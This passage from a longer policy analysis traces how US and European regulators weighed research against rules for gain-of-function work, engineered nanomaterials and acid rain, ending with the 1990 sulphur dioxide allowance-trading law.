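Federal rules still do not fully cover privately funded laboratories. President Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (May 2025) suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research while officials wrote a new policy, due in 120 days. The term refers to experiments that make a germ or toxin more harmful, for instance by helping it to spread. The order also gave officials 180 days to prepare a strategy for research without federal money and to propose any legislation they would need.

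The U.S. government released the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. If proposed work might become such research, an independent body must review it before an agency decides whether to fund it. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

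An institution that receives any federal money for life sciences must also check its privately funded projects and report the risky ones each year. This requirement reaches much further than the 1976 guidelines did. But a laboratory with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, and warned that failing to do so may affect its chances of federal funding later. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require a further statute, and a group of officials will explore the options for private work. The strategy due in November 2025 was evidently not complete.

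The gap is narrower than it was in 1976 because separate regulations now control who may possess certain listed dangerous germs and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. But a private laboratory may still take an unlisted germ and make it more dangerous. Kennedy's licences would have covered at least the recombinant DNA part of that work.

Scientists again object to a broad prohibition. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would impede the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should instead invest in safe facilities and training (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The society has an interest in research funding, as it did in 1977, but some supporters of tighter regulation also criticize the policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky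 Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even they fear the vague wording will make the rules less clear.

In August 2026 the NIH proposed to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines with a broader policy on biohazards, including naturally occurring germs that cause human disease. The draft would cover all relevant laboratory research at any institution with NIH funding, whoever paid for the project. For research elsewhere, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) asked the public to suggest "strategies for encouraging voluntary compliance".

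## Nanotechnology: agreement on safety research, disagreement on rules, 2003 to 2017

Regulators faced the same problem with nanotechnology as with biotechnology, which was how to fit new products into laws that Congress had written for older ones. An engineered nanomaterial is a material deliberately made with features between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Volcanoes and diesel engines also produce particles this small, but the dispute was about manufactured ones, such as the silver particles that kill bacteria in clothing and the carbon nanotubes that strengthen tennis rackets.

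A familiar chemical can behave differently at this size, partly because it has more surface. If a manufacturer makes a powder with particles 20 nanometres across instead of 2,000, the same weight of powder has a million times as many particles and 100 times as much surface, where the material reacts with its surroundings. Some very small particles can also enter cells or pass from the lungs into the blood. Maynard (2006), in *Nanotechnology*, describes a study in which rats died within 30 minutes of exposure to a quantity of nanoparticles that would have been a safe daily dose of the ordinary material. Nobody planned to sell those particles, and the researchers had not been looking for a hazard.

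The main American chemicals law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, identified a chemical by its molecules and generally treated a larger quantity as a larger risk. Titanium dioxide nanoparticles have the same molecules as the pigment in white paint, so they legally counted as an existing chemical. A company could avoid the usual review of a new chemical if it made no more than 10,000 kilograms a year. If the hazard depends on surface area, 10,000 kilograms of the fine powder described above could do as much harm as a million kilograms of the coarse one.

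In *Managing the Effects of Nanotechnology* (2006), J. Clarence Davies, a former EPA official who had written the original version of the Act, described a worse flaw. If the EPA knew too little about a new chemical to judge it, the agency could usually restrict the chemical only by showing that it might pose an unreasonable risk. Davies called the provision a "Catch 22" because the agency often could not show this without the missing information.

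### The 2003 act and the 1 per cent

President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in December 2003. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years and gave a firmer legal basis to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which had coordinated federal research since 2001. According to Maynard, the Act emphasised American leadership, productivity and getting research into commercial use. It also called for research on ethical, legal and environmental concerns, but it set no minimum share of funding for that research and did not require any agency to decide afterwards whether to regulate.

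The industry had not asked for regulation, so the Act did not replace such a request. The strongest demand came from the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, which called in 2002 for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Davies knew of no other organisation that wanted a ban. Congress funded the research first, and the argument over rules grew as people asked how much of the research was about safety.

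The government initially estimated its spending on risk research at $100 million a year. Critics objected that this included work with no obvious bearing on risk, and in 2005 the government published a stricter figure of $38.5 million. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a Washington research group whose chief science adviser was Andrew Maynard, made its own inventory of federally funded projects. It separated projects with some relevance to risk from those specifically about the hazards of engineered nanomaterials.

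| $ million a year | Government's figure | Some relevance to risk | Highly relevant to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 24.0 | 19.0 | 2.5 |
| EPA | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Other agencies | 7.4 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Total | 38.5 | 30.6 | 10.8 |
| Share of the $1.06 billion budget request | 3.6% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

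The government's figures are budget estimates for the 2006 fiscal year, while Maynard's are for spending in 2005, but he thought the difference was too large for the dates to explain. More than three quarters of the difference came from the National Science Foundation. The broader category included projects to develop new uses of nanotechnology and studies of particles produced unintentionally, such as welding fumes. Maynard acknowledged that some of this work could help toxicologists, and several agencies had given his group little information, so his $10.8 million is better read as a careful estimate than as an exact total.

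The disagreement persisted as spending rose. In *U.S. nanotechnology risk research funding*, Maynard (2008) reported that the government now put its risk research for 2006 at $68 million. In testimony to Congress that month, Maynard (2008) estimated that about $13 million of the 2006 spending was highly relevant, so the total varied about fivefold depending on the definition used.

The money also went to a narrow range of questions. Maynard's group found 24 projects on the lungs and none specifically on the gut, although companies were already selling food supplements they said contained nanomaterials. Carbon-based materials received about 80 per cent of the funding the group could assign to six common types of material, but appeared in only about a third of the consumer products using those types. Silver appeared in nearly as many. The National Nanotechnology Initiative could not correct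 this because it had no budget of its own and no power to tell agencies what to study.

When Maynard presented his report in Washington in 2006, he opened a jar of calcium powder containing nanoparticles and let a puff of it rise into the air. According to Physics Today's *Nanotech risk research needs strategy, money* (2006), he asked whether it was safe to breathe and told the audience that nobody knew. He wanted at least $100 million over two years for highly relevant risk research, with more of it going to the agencies responsible for health and the environment.

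### What DuPont and Environmental Defense agreed on

The best-known request for more risk research came from Fred Krupp, head of the campaign group Environmental Defense (now the Environmental Defense Fund), and Chad Holliday, head of the chemical company DuPont. In *Let's Get Nanotech Right*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, Krupp and Holliday (2005) asked the government to raise the share of nanotechnology funding spent on studying health and environmental risks from 4 per cent to about 10. They pointed out that chlorofluorocarbons had replaced poisonous refrigerants in 1928 and that scientists discovered only decades later that the new gases were destroying the ozone layer.

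Ten per cent of the federal nanotechnology budget would have been a little over $100 million a year. The Environmental Defense Fund separately argued for $100 million, noting that this was still a small fraction of development spending. Maynard's figure was half as much a year, but he would have counted only highly relevant work. An agency could have met Krupp and Holliday's target partly by relabelling projects it was already funding.

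Holliday had commercial reasons to support the research. The article mentions liability and market risks, and a scare about one firm's product could have hurt every company in the field. Taxpayers would also have paid for work that helped DuPont judge its own materials. These motives do not make the request less sensible, since Environmental Defense, which sold no nanomaterials, wanted the same thing.

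The two men wrote that existing rules should be "reassessed and changed as needed", and that companies should test new products before selling them. They named a percentage for research but no specific legal duty. Their request to government for research is clear and scores 1 on the five-step scale, but the passage on regulation could fit almost any step. DuPont could read it as a call for minor adjustments, and Environmental Defense as a call for much more.

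Five days before the article appeared, a coalition including Greenpeace and the Natural Resources Defense Council had made a more specific request, asking the EPA to treat every engineered nanomaterial as a new chemical. Companies would then have had to notify the agency before starting production (at least step 3), and the agency could have imposed restrictions.

DuPont and Environmental Defense both sent witnesses to a hearing on nanotechnology's safety, according to the record of the U.S. House of Representatives. They had also begun to work together. Environmental Defense and DuPont's *Nano Risk Framework Executive Summary* dates their partnership to less than three months after the article. In June 2007 they launched the framework, as Environmental Defense (2007) announced. It was a procedure for companies to follow with each material:

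- describe the material and its intended use
- trace it from manufacture to disposal
- assess the hazards and likely exposure
- choose protective measures
- decide whether to proceed, and record the reasons
- review the decision as new evidence appears

DuPont tried the framework on three materials. One was an iron powder that engineers inject into polluted groundwater to break down toxic chemicals. DuPont decided not to consider using the powder at its own sites until it knew more about what the particles turned into. So the framework could lead a willing company to refuse a material, but nobody could force other companies to follow it.

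Environmental groups and unions attacked the draft framework in an open letter in April 2007. Chen reported in *Nanotech Critics Warn Against Industry Self-Regulation* that they feared the appearance of self-regulation would replace government oversight. Environmental Defense staff had anticipated part of this objection in a 2005 article in Issues in Science and Technology, *Getting Nanotechnology Right the First Time*, which warned that new products were outpacing efforts to understand them. The passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Corporate standards of care needed for nanotech* explains that federal agencies were unlikely to act in time for the materials already reaching the market, so industry had to take the lead "for the near term". The framework was meant to serve until regulation arrived. The critics worried that it would make the lack of regulation easier to tolerate, but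 there is no evidence that officials delayed a rule because of it.

### Davies's new law

Davies began his 2006 study assuming that existing laws would be enough, but changed his mind as he reviewed them. Drugs already needed approval, but cosmetics were "essentially unregulated", and inspectors usually could not detect nanoparticles in a factory's air or waste without expensive equipment.

Under the law he outlined, a manufacturer would submit a "sustainability plan" before selling a product. The plan would describe the material's life cycle, give test results, propose labels and restrictions, and explain why any remaining risk was acceptable. The government could approve the plan, change it or reject it. The manufacturer would have to show that the product was safe enough, whereas existing law mostly required the EPA to show that a chemical was dangerous.

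This is prior approval, at step 5, but Davies would have exempted drugs, pesticides and other products that agencies already reviewed properly, along with products already on the market. He thought exemptions might cover 80 or 90 per cent of nanotechnology products, since officials could not review them all. He also accepted that delays could put small firms out of business and that larger companies would have an advantage. DuPont does not seem to have campaigned for such a law, though a follower of Stigler might have expected it to.

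Davies called passing a new law to regulate products "close to impossible" in the political climate of the time. His advice for the next president, which Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotech* (2008) announced that July, relied more on steps an administration could take quickly. In *Nanotechnology Oversight*, he recommended $100 million for risk research in 2009 and $150 million in 2010, and wanted agencies to define nanomaterials as "new" substances under existing laws. He combined the environmental groups' legal request with the research budget that the companies could support.

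Davies (2009) went further still in *Oversight of Next Generation Nanotechnology*, proposing a Department of Environmental and Consumer Protection that would combine the EPA with the agencies for workplace safety, consumer products, and ocean and earth science. He thought separate agencies, each with its own narrow law, could not keep up with technologies that crossed their boundaries. Putting the scientific agencies inside the regulator would also have linked research directly to decisions about rules. Congress neither passed the law nor created the department.

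### Two voluntary programmes

Britain and the United States instead asked companies to report what they were making. The British environment department, Defra, argued that there was too little evidence to tell whether existing controls were adequate. It consulted more than 120 organisations on a voluntary scheme and received 37 replies (Defra, 2009). The companies' reports, together with government research, were meant to allow a better-informed debate about "the nature of appropriate controls". This is the argument for doing research before regulating, although companies already held much of the missing information.

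Researchers and industry welcomed the scheme when it opened in September 2006. The Science Media Centre's *scientists respond to DEFRA's nanotechnology voluntary reporting scheme* quotes Gabriel Aeppli, director of the London Centre for Nanotechnology, as saying that because the scheme was voluntary and flexible, paperwork should not deter British innovation. The chairman of the industry's trade association called it a very important step towards appropriate controls, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*. The Royal Society had broadly supported the scheme during the consultation, provided it did not delay research on health and the environment.

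The American programme took longer to begin. The EPA held its first public meeting about a voluntary scheme in June 2005 and opened the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. Companies would send in information they already had for the basic part and help pay for new tests in the in-depth part.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | September 2006 | January 2008 |
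| Invitations | Open to companies and researchers | More than 150 companies and 11 trade associations approached directly |
| Submissions | 13 by the end | 29 by December 2008, covering 123 materials |
| Companies that agreed to new testing | Not part of the scheme | 4 |
| Official response | More information needed; a revised scheme planned | "Successful", with large gaps |

Defra's scheme had received only nine submissions by May 2008, seven from industry and two from academics, with none in the latest quarter. The department had begun funding a telephone survey to learn more about companies in the field (Bergeson 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). It could not calculate a participation rate because it did not know how many companies could have reported.

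The American figures allow a better test. Even if all 29 participants were among the companies and associations that the EPA had approached, fewer than one in five took part. The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) compared the submissions with a commercial database of nanomaterials and an inventory of consumer products, and identified 91 existing chemicals that companies seemed to be selling in nanoscale form. Participants had reported on 28 of them, and only 15 of those reports concerned commercial production. When each size and shape is counted separately, companies had left about 90 per cent of the materials likely to be on the market unreported. The comparison probably exaggerates the shortfall somewhat, because the database included foreign suppliers and some products outside the EPA's control.

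In their submissions, companies described their materials, uses and safety practices, but very few included studies of the most important questions, how toxic the materials were and where they went in the environment. Many marked information as confidential, so the EPA could not publish it. The agency concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

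The EPA nevertheless had grounds for calling the programme successful. In less than a year, its staff had learned a good deal about what companies made and how they protected workers. The submissions helped the agency find several firms that should have filed compulsory notices for carbon nanotubes and related materials. The programme was useful as a survey, but it produced little evidence about hazard or exposure. The Environmental Defense Fund emphasised this failure in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009).

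Davies had predicted the main weakness in 2006, when he wrote that a voluntary programme may miss those it most needs to include, such as small firms with risky products and "large firms with small consciences". He had also thought the incentives might be enough to attract participants, which proved optimistic. Reporting earned a company some goodwill but also gave a regulator information that could lead to restrictions. Many biotechnology companies had complied voluntarily with the NIH guidelines, but they expected to need federal approval for their products, whereas most makers of nanomaterials did not.

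The law firm WilmerHale told companies in *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data* (2008) that they shared an interest in the programme's success, because better data would give the EPA a "more informed (and thus rational) basis for future action". It also argued that existing chemical laws already applied to nanomaterials, but a company could accept both points and still leave the reporting to others.

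In November 2008 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent body that advised the British government, recommended mandatory reporting. UK Government (2009) declined to introduce it immediately and promised a revised scheme that might be voluntary at first. Ministers would reconsider compulsion if industry did not respond. They also rejected a legal duty for companies to report a reasonable suspicion that a material was dangerous. The government thus answered a step 3 recommendation with another step 2 scheme, although the first had attracted few responses.

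The ministers' stated reason was that they did not want to add to companies' burdens when European chemical law might soon require reporting. Industry had plainly liked the voluntary approach, but nobody has produced a letter or draft showing that companies secured the second scheme. Britain never set up a compulsory national register.

### The binding rules that followed

The EPA was already regulating some nanomaterials one at a time. Between January 2005 and the end of 2008, it reviewed more than fifty notices for new nanoscale chemicals. Where it saw a need, it issued orders that limited uses and releases or required gloves, respirators and tests. These orders were binding (step 4), and the agency could issue them without a new law or a complete research programme.

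The notice requirements covered only materials that counted as new. In October 2008 the EPA confirmed that carbon nanotubes were legally distinct from graphite because the carbon atoms in the two materials are arranged differently, so nanotube makers had to file a notice. Companies that made nanoscale silver or titanium dioxide generally did not, because the molecules were already on the official list and the law did not consider particle size, even though the size gave these products their commercial value.

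Other governments began to move from voluntary to compulsory reporting. *Nano reporting goes mandatory* (Denison, 2009) described plans for compulsory reporting in France and Canada, and a Californian order that gave several dozen companies, universities and laboratories a year to submit information on carbon nanotubes. Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, thought the voluntary phase might be over. Davies had doubted that any state would act alone while states were competing for high-technology industry, but California did. Canada's survey, which Denison expected within weeks, did not begin until 2015.

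The EPA also announced in January 2009 that it would consider compulsory reporting. It proposed a rule in 2015 and issued it in January 2017, nine years after the voluntary programme opened. Companies that had made or processed certain nanoscale materials in the previous three years had to report once, by August 2018. They had to state how much they made, how they used it, how people might be exposed and what they knew about its effects. A company planning a new form of such a material generally had to report 135 days before production.

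The rule scores 3. It required companies to report information they had or could reasonably obtain, but it did not require new tests and it exempted small companies. The EPA had requested much the same information in the basic part of its voluntary programme. That programme's failure gave the agency a good argument for compulsory reporting, but it had had the legal power to require reporting since 1976, so the voluntary stage may have delayed the rule by most of a decade.

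Congress made a larger change in June 2016, for reasons that had little to do with nanotechnology. It amended the Toxic Substances Control Act to require the EPA to restrict a new chemical when the agency lacked enough information to judge the risk. This dealt with Davies's Catch-22, but the law still did not treat a nanoscale version of an existing chemical as new.

France passed its reporting law in 2010, and companies made their first declarations in 2013. Anyone who produces, imports or distributes at least 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form must report its identity, quantity and uses annually or face a fine. In the first year, companies filed more than 3,400 declarations covering about 500,000 tonnes, whereas Britain's scheme had drawn 13 submissions in two years. The two counts are not directly comparable, because France included distributors and long-established materials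 such as carbon black, which is used in tyres, but this does not explain the whole difference.

Although reporting was compulsory, a 2020 review of the register by the French health and safety agency found that many of the descriptions were too incomplete or poor to support a risk assessment. A company can meet a deadline with a badly completed form, so a regulator needs staff to check what companies submit.

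The European Union worked mainly through its general chemical law, REACH, which requires companies to register substances they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year. In 2009 the British government acknowledged that this threshold was a poor fit for nanomaterials and urged a quick review. The Union changed the law in 2018, and since January 2020 companies have had to describe the nanoscale forms of their registered substances and assess the safety of those forms, but the one-tonne threshold remains. The Union acted sooner on cosmetics, and since 2013 manufacturers have had to mark nanomaterials on the ingredients list and notify officials of most of them six months before sale.

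### No large harm, and little exposure data

People who preferred research to new laws can cite later evidence in their support. *Urgent need for new testing and regulation for nanoparticles, says Royal Commission* (CosmeticsDesign-Europe, 2008) reports that the Commission "looked hard for evidence" of harm to people or the environment and found none. The Commission also rejected a general ban. Nobody has since traced a major epidemic or ecological disaster to an engineered nanomaterial. Davies's approval system would have delayed many products that now look harmless.

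An early alarm also shows how a hasty rule might have gone wrong. In 2006 a German company recalled a bathroom sealant called Magic Nano after users had trouble breathing and some went to hospital. Newspapers treated it as nanotechnology's first accident, but the spray turned out to contain no nanoparticles, so a ban on nanoparticles in sprays would not have covered it. But no official had checked the claim on the label, and a reporting law might have established whether the spray contained nanoparticles before anyone used it.

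Maynard agreed in 2006 that there was no well-documented case of harm, but thought this could mislead because nobody was systematically looking for one. To link an illness to a nanomaterial, a doctor would need to know who had worked with it, how much they had breathed in and for how long. Neither voluntary programme collected much information of this kind. Some diseases would also take decades to appear. In 2008 researchers at the University of Edinburgh injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found that certain forms caused reactions like those to some asbestos fibres. The experiment did not show that nanotubes cause cancer in people, and workers are not exposed to them by injection. But asbestos often takes more than 20 years to cause cancer, so the lack of documented cases in 2008 was weak evidence that nanotubes were safe.

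The gap in research on the gut also had consequences. No project in Maynard's inventory had specifically addressed the gut, although people had for decades eaten sweets whitened with titanium dioxide, an additive in which up to half the particles can be smaller than 100 nanometres. In 2021 Europe's food safety authority concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe because it could not rule out DNA damage, and the European Union banned it the following year. Britain and the United States continued to allow it, and experts still disagreed about whether it was dangerous.

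The absence of known harm is therefore a fair argument against requiring approval for every nanomaterial, but a poor one against compulsory reporting. Reports on who made which nanomaterials, and who was exposed to them, would have helped to show whether the materials were safe or were causing harm that nobody had noticed.

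## Acid rain: a ten-year research programme followed by a binding law

In 1980 the US Congress funded research on acid rain but gave regulators no new powers, much as it later did with nanotechnology. With acid rain, though, a strong rule followed in November 1990, when President George H. W. Bush signed a law to halve power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions, with heavy fines for any company that exceeded its limit. The research programme had not yet published its final assessment, so its findings can't fully explain the law.

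### From chimney to lake

When a power station burns coal, sulphur in the coal combines with oxygen and leaves the chimney as sulphur dioxide gas. In the air, oxidants such as ozone convert some of the gas into sulphates, which combine with water vapour to form sulphuric acid. Nitrogen oxides from power stations and vehicles form nitric acid in a similar way. Wind can carry the pollution hundreds of miles before it comes down in rain, snow or fog. According to EPRI Journal's *Acid Rain Research* (1983), a special issue from the electric utilities' research institute, about half of the acid in the north-eastern United States arrived dry, as gases and particles that turned acidic when they touched moisture.

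Chemists measure acidity on the pH scale, where a fall of one unit means ten times as much acid. Carbon dioxide alone gives rain a pH of about 5.6, and natural sulphur and nitrogen can lower it to between 4.5 and 5 even over remote oceans. Rain in the industrial region from the Midwest to New England had a pH of 4.0 to 4.5, making it roughly 13 to 40 times as acidic as rain with a pH of 5.6. Lime in soil and rock neutralises acid, but many lakes in New York's Adirondack Mountains have little lime around them, and some of these lakes lost their fish.

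Earlier federal standards had made the problem worse. In the 1970s they limited sulphur dioxide at ground level near power stations. Utilities complied partly by building more than 400 tall chimneys, many of them over 500 feet high, which sent the gas far downwind (Schmalensee and Stavins, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, 2012).

### The 1980 act

President Jimmy Carter recommended a ten-year research programme in August 1979, according to a history from the National Academies. Congress created it the following June in the Acid Precipitation Act, and it became known as the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP). The heads of the Agriculture Department, the EPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration jointly chaired the task force in charge. Nine other agencies and four national laboratories had seats on it. Their main questions were:

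- where the acid-forming emissions came from
- how the atmosphere moved and changed them
- which areas were at risk
- how soils, lakes, crops and forests responded to a given dose
- how much the damage cost, and what the remedies would cost

Congress initially capped spending on the whole programme at $50 million, unless later laws raised the limit. The 1987 budget alone reached $85.6 million, and the total came to $537 million, according to the Bangor Daily News article *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster*.

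The act connected this research to regulation only loosely. One of its stated purposes was to use the results to limit harmful emissions where "necessary and practicable", and the task force had to make periodic recommendations to Congress. But the text in the U.S. Code (1994) rules out "any new regulatory authority", and the act did not require anyone to decide in 1990 whether to regulate. It therefore scores 1 on the five-step scale. Another part of the law ordered a study of carbon dioxide, a forerunner of the later climate research programmes.

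Canada, environmental groups and the north-eastern states had called for controls. Utilities and coal companies had not, so Carter's research programme did not weaken an industry request for regulation.

### Waiting for better evidence

In October 1980 Senator Wendell Ford of Kentucky, a coal state, asked Congress's audit office, the GAO, whether to regulate at once or "wait until better scientific information is available". President Ronald Reagan's administration preferred to wait. Oran wrote in *An Acid Reign*, a student newspaper column from March 1984, that the administration had claimed for two years that there was not enough research to take a position. *Research timetables for acid rain*, an article in a minerals trade journal, reported that the administration wanted Congress to defer or even abandon the pending bills. The article also called the claim that Midwestern pollution caused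 acid rain in Canada and New England "at present, conjecture". It proposed a review every three years, with mandatory controls only if research had gone disappointingly slowly, which would have given coal companies a reason to want quick answers.

The opponents' best scientific argument was that cutting sulphur dioxide emissions might not reduce acid rain proportionally. If the air did not contain enough oxidant to convert all the sulphur dioxide to acid, utilities could remove half of the gas and barely reduce the acid, because the remaining half would still use up the available oxidant.

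A National Research Council committee examined this possibility in a June 1983 report. Nitrogen oxides turn into nitrate easily, so if a shortage of oxidant were limiting the conversion of sulphur dioxide to sulphate, the ratio of sulphate to nitrate in rain should have been lower than the ratio of sulphur dioxide to nitrogen oxides in emissions. The committee found that the two ratios were similar across eastern North America. Thirteen years of samples from Hubbard Brook, a research forest in New Hampshire, also showed no sign of the effect. The committee concluded that there was "no evidence for a strong nonlinearity", so over a large region and a long period, a given percentage cut in emissions should produce about the same percentage cut in the sulphate that falls.

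That month a White House panel led by the oceanographer William Nierenberg warned that the damage might become irreversible if governments waited for definite knowledge. It recommended that "steps should be taken now", starting with the most cost-effective. The panel did not say how much emissions should be cut, as the utility trade press noted in *Flurry of reports call for action to fight acid rain*.

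Neither review could show which power stations were acidifying which lakes. The Research Council's committee warned against relying on existing models to make that link, and the utilities focused on this gap in knowledge. In November 1983 *EPRI Journal* asked whether halving Midwestern emissions would guarantee less acidic rain in the Adirondacks, and answered, "No one can say." EPRI's research head, Richard Balzhiser, promised that an expanded national programme could answer the key questions by 1988. He preferred new clean-coal technology to the costly refitting of "middle-aged boilers". On 22 March 1984 Richard Kerch, who managed air quality for Consolidation Coal, still described the subject as "enmeshed in controversy" in *Acid Deposition*, a review for a mining symposium (Kerch 1984).

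The utilities were right about the gap in the models, but it mattered mainly for a plan to clean up particular power stations, and much less for a law that cut emissions across the whole region. In December 1984 the GAO concluded that science alone could not settle whether to act or wait.

### What the White House papers show

Some of Reagan's staff doubted that research would be enough. Papers from December 1983, filed with *Acid Rain Meeting*, a memorandum by the White House aide Craig Fuller (1983), assess several options, including doubling the acid rain research budget from $27.6 million to about $55 million. Officials called this scientifically sound but "not politically acceptable by itself", because it would look like stonewalling. The only advantage they listed for simply accelerating the existing programme was "Not committing to expensive control program."

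The papers include a draft announcement in which Reagan would have promised talks with Canada leading to "substantial reductions in sulfur dioxide emissions in both countries". About six weeks later, in his State of the Union address on 25 January 1984, he instead proposed "a research program that doubles our current funding", along with work to restore lakes and develop cleaner technology (EPA Journal, 1984).

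This is unusually good evidence of softening, because the two texts had the same purpose and were written only weeks apart. The papers don't show who removed the emission cuts. The objections in them are mostly about cost, lawsuits, and regional and coal-industry politics, and few concern missing evidence. Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, similarly objected to a modest plan from the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, saying it would cost "$5000 a fish".

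The Reagan administration continued to favour research even after its own envoy lost patience with more study. In September 1985 Drew Lewis, whom Reagan had appointed to work on acid rain with Canada, compared denying its cause to denying that smoking causes cancer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan’s Emissary on Acid Rain Calls for Action*. Four months later he complained, "We can't keep studying this thing to death" (quoted in Time's *Calling for a $5 Billion Remedy*). But he and his Canadian counterpart recommended spending $5 billion on cleaner ways to burn coal, with industry paying half. Reagan accepted the idea and in March 1987 promised to seek the government's $2.5 billion share, according to a White House statement (1987). The money was for research into preventing the harm, and power stations did not have to use the results.

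### How the deadlock ended

The dispute in Congress was largely about who would pay. Most of the cost would fall on the Midwest, while much of the benefit would go to the north-east. John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the House energy committee, blocked the bills. The coal industry was divided. Western producers of low-sulphur coal stood to gain if utilities switched fuels, but Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal said switching would eliminate more than 40,000 mining jobs. If a law became unavoidable, the Eastern producers privately preferred one that required scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from chimney gas.

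*Acid rain wars*, an article in the environmental magazine Sierra, reported that a bipartisan House bill in 1986 would have required an emissions cut of 10 million tons within ten years. The bill failed, but Congress adopted the same figure in 1990. Research findings from the years in between therefore don't explain the size of the cut.

In January 1989, Bush, who had promised in his campaign to reduce acid rain, replaced Reagan as president. The same month, George Mitchell of Maine, who had sponsored acid rain bills, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a defender of high-sulphur coal, as Senate majority leader. Bush proposed his own bill that summer. It included a trading system that the Environmental Defense Fund had helped to design and that was expected to make large cuts in emissions at a lower cost.

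Trading also let legislators give valuable emission permits to particular states and companies without raising the national limit, and they used this to win votes. Byrd's proposal to add compensation for miners failed by one vote. The Senate then passed its bill by 89 votes to 11, and the House passed its version by 401 to 21.

| Date | Research | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| June 1980 | Congress creates the ten-year programme | No new powers |
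| June 1983 | Two reviews strengthen the case for cuts | |
| January 1984 | Reagan proposes doubling the budget | None proposed |
| 1986 | | House bill seeks a 10-million-ton cut |
| 1987 | NAPAP issues its interim assessment | |
| Summer 1989 | | Bush proposes a cap with trading |
| November 1990 | | Bush signs the law |
| 1991 | NAPAP publishes its final assessment | |
| January 1995 | | First limits take effect |

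Legislators did know much of what the programme had found. The interim assessment was late, partly because managers had underestimated how long the review would take, according to GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987). But NAPAP's scientists presented most of their final results at a conference in February 1990. Their final draft treated acid rain as a long-term problem that needed controls but was not a crisis, and both sides welcomed it. In his article *Acid Rain* (winter 1990), the programme's former research director, J. Laurence Kulp, criticised the bills before Congress as a crash effort.

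### The cap and the allowances

The 1990 law aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. From 1995 it limited emissions from the 263 dirtiest coal-burning units, nearly all of them east of the Mississippi. From 2000 it capped emissions from about 3,200 units at 8.95 million tons a year, half of what power stations had emitted in 1980.

The government gave companies allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. A company could use its allowances, sell them or save them for later. Monitors in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, and the government fined companies $2,000 for each ton they emitted without an allowance. These rules are at step 4, a binding standard with penalties.

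Suppose two power stations must each cut 10,000 tons. The first can do it for $200 a ton and the second for $600, so together they spend $8 million. With trading, the first station cuts 20,000 tons for $4 million and sells its 10,000 spare allowances to the second for, say, $400 each. Each station saves $2 million, and total emissions are the same.

Power stations' emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while electricity from coal rose by a quarter. Emissions met the long-term target in 2007 and were down to 5.1 million tons by 2010. Schmalensee and Stavins report that trading cut costs by 15 to 90 per cent compared with various conventional rules. The range is wide because nobody knows which rule Congress would otherwise have chosen. Stavins had directed a 1988 project that promoted such trading, so he had a stake in its success. But he and Schmalensee acknowledge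 that railway deregulation, which made western low-sulphur coal cheaper to ship, accounted for about a third of the early reductions.

### Whether the research delayed the law or improved it

Opponents of controls plainly used the programme to gain time. The best evidence is the White House papers, which show that officials valued more research partly because it did not commit them to anything expensive. But NAPAP probably did not cause the whole ten-year delay. Even without it, Dingell could have blocked the bills, and Reagan could have vetoed any that passed.

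The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* takes the opposite view, treating the 1990 law as the programme's legacy. This is partly right, because NAPAP had compiled an inventory of emissions from individual power stations in 1985, and Congress wrote that inventory into the law's definitions, where it helped determine how many allowances many units received. Without such reliable figures, companies could have disputed their shares much more easily.

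The programme's models contributed less. In 1989 the atmospheric chemist Stephen Schwartz wrote in *Acid Deposition* that credible calculations linking particular sources to the acid in particular places were "not yet at hand", and that policy would have to rest on other considerations. The trading system did not need such calculations, because an allowance covered one ton of emissions wherever the company used it. This was a reasonable simplification because the Research Council had found in 1983 that pollution mixed thoroughly across the region.

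NAPAP also did not tell Congress how large a cut was worth making. The review *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls* found key gaps in the final assessment's treatment of costs and benefits. Officials chose a cut of 10 million tons largely because they believed costs would rise steeply beyond that point, and because it was big enough to satisfy environmental groups and keep Bush's promise.

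Both sides missed the law's main benefit, which was better human health. Later estimates put the law's total benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, more than 95 per cent of them from better health, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Lakes recovered more slowly than people had hoped. Sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that damage the lungs and heart, but most of the evidence on these particles appeared in the decade after the law passed. If Congress had waited for NAPAP's final assessment, it would still not have known the best reason to act.

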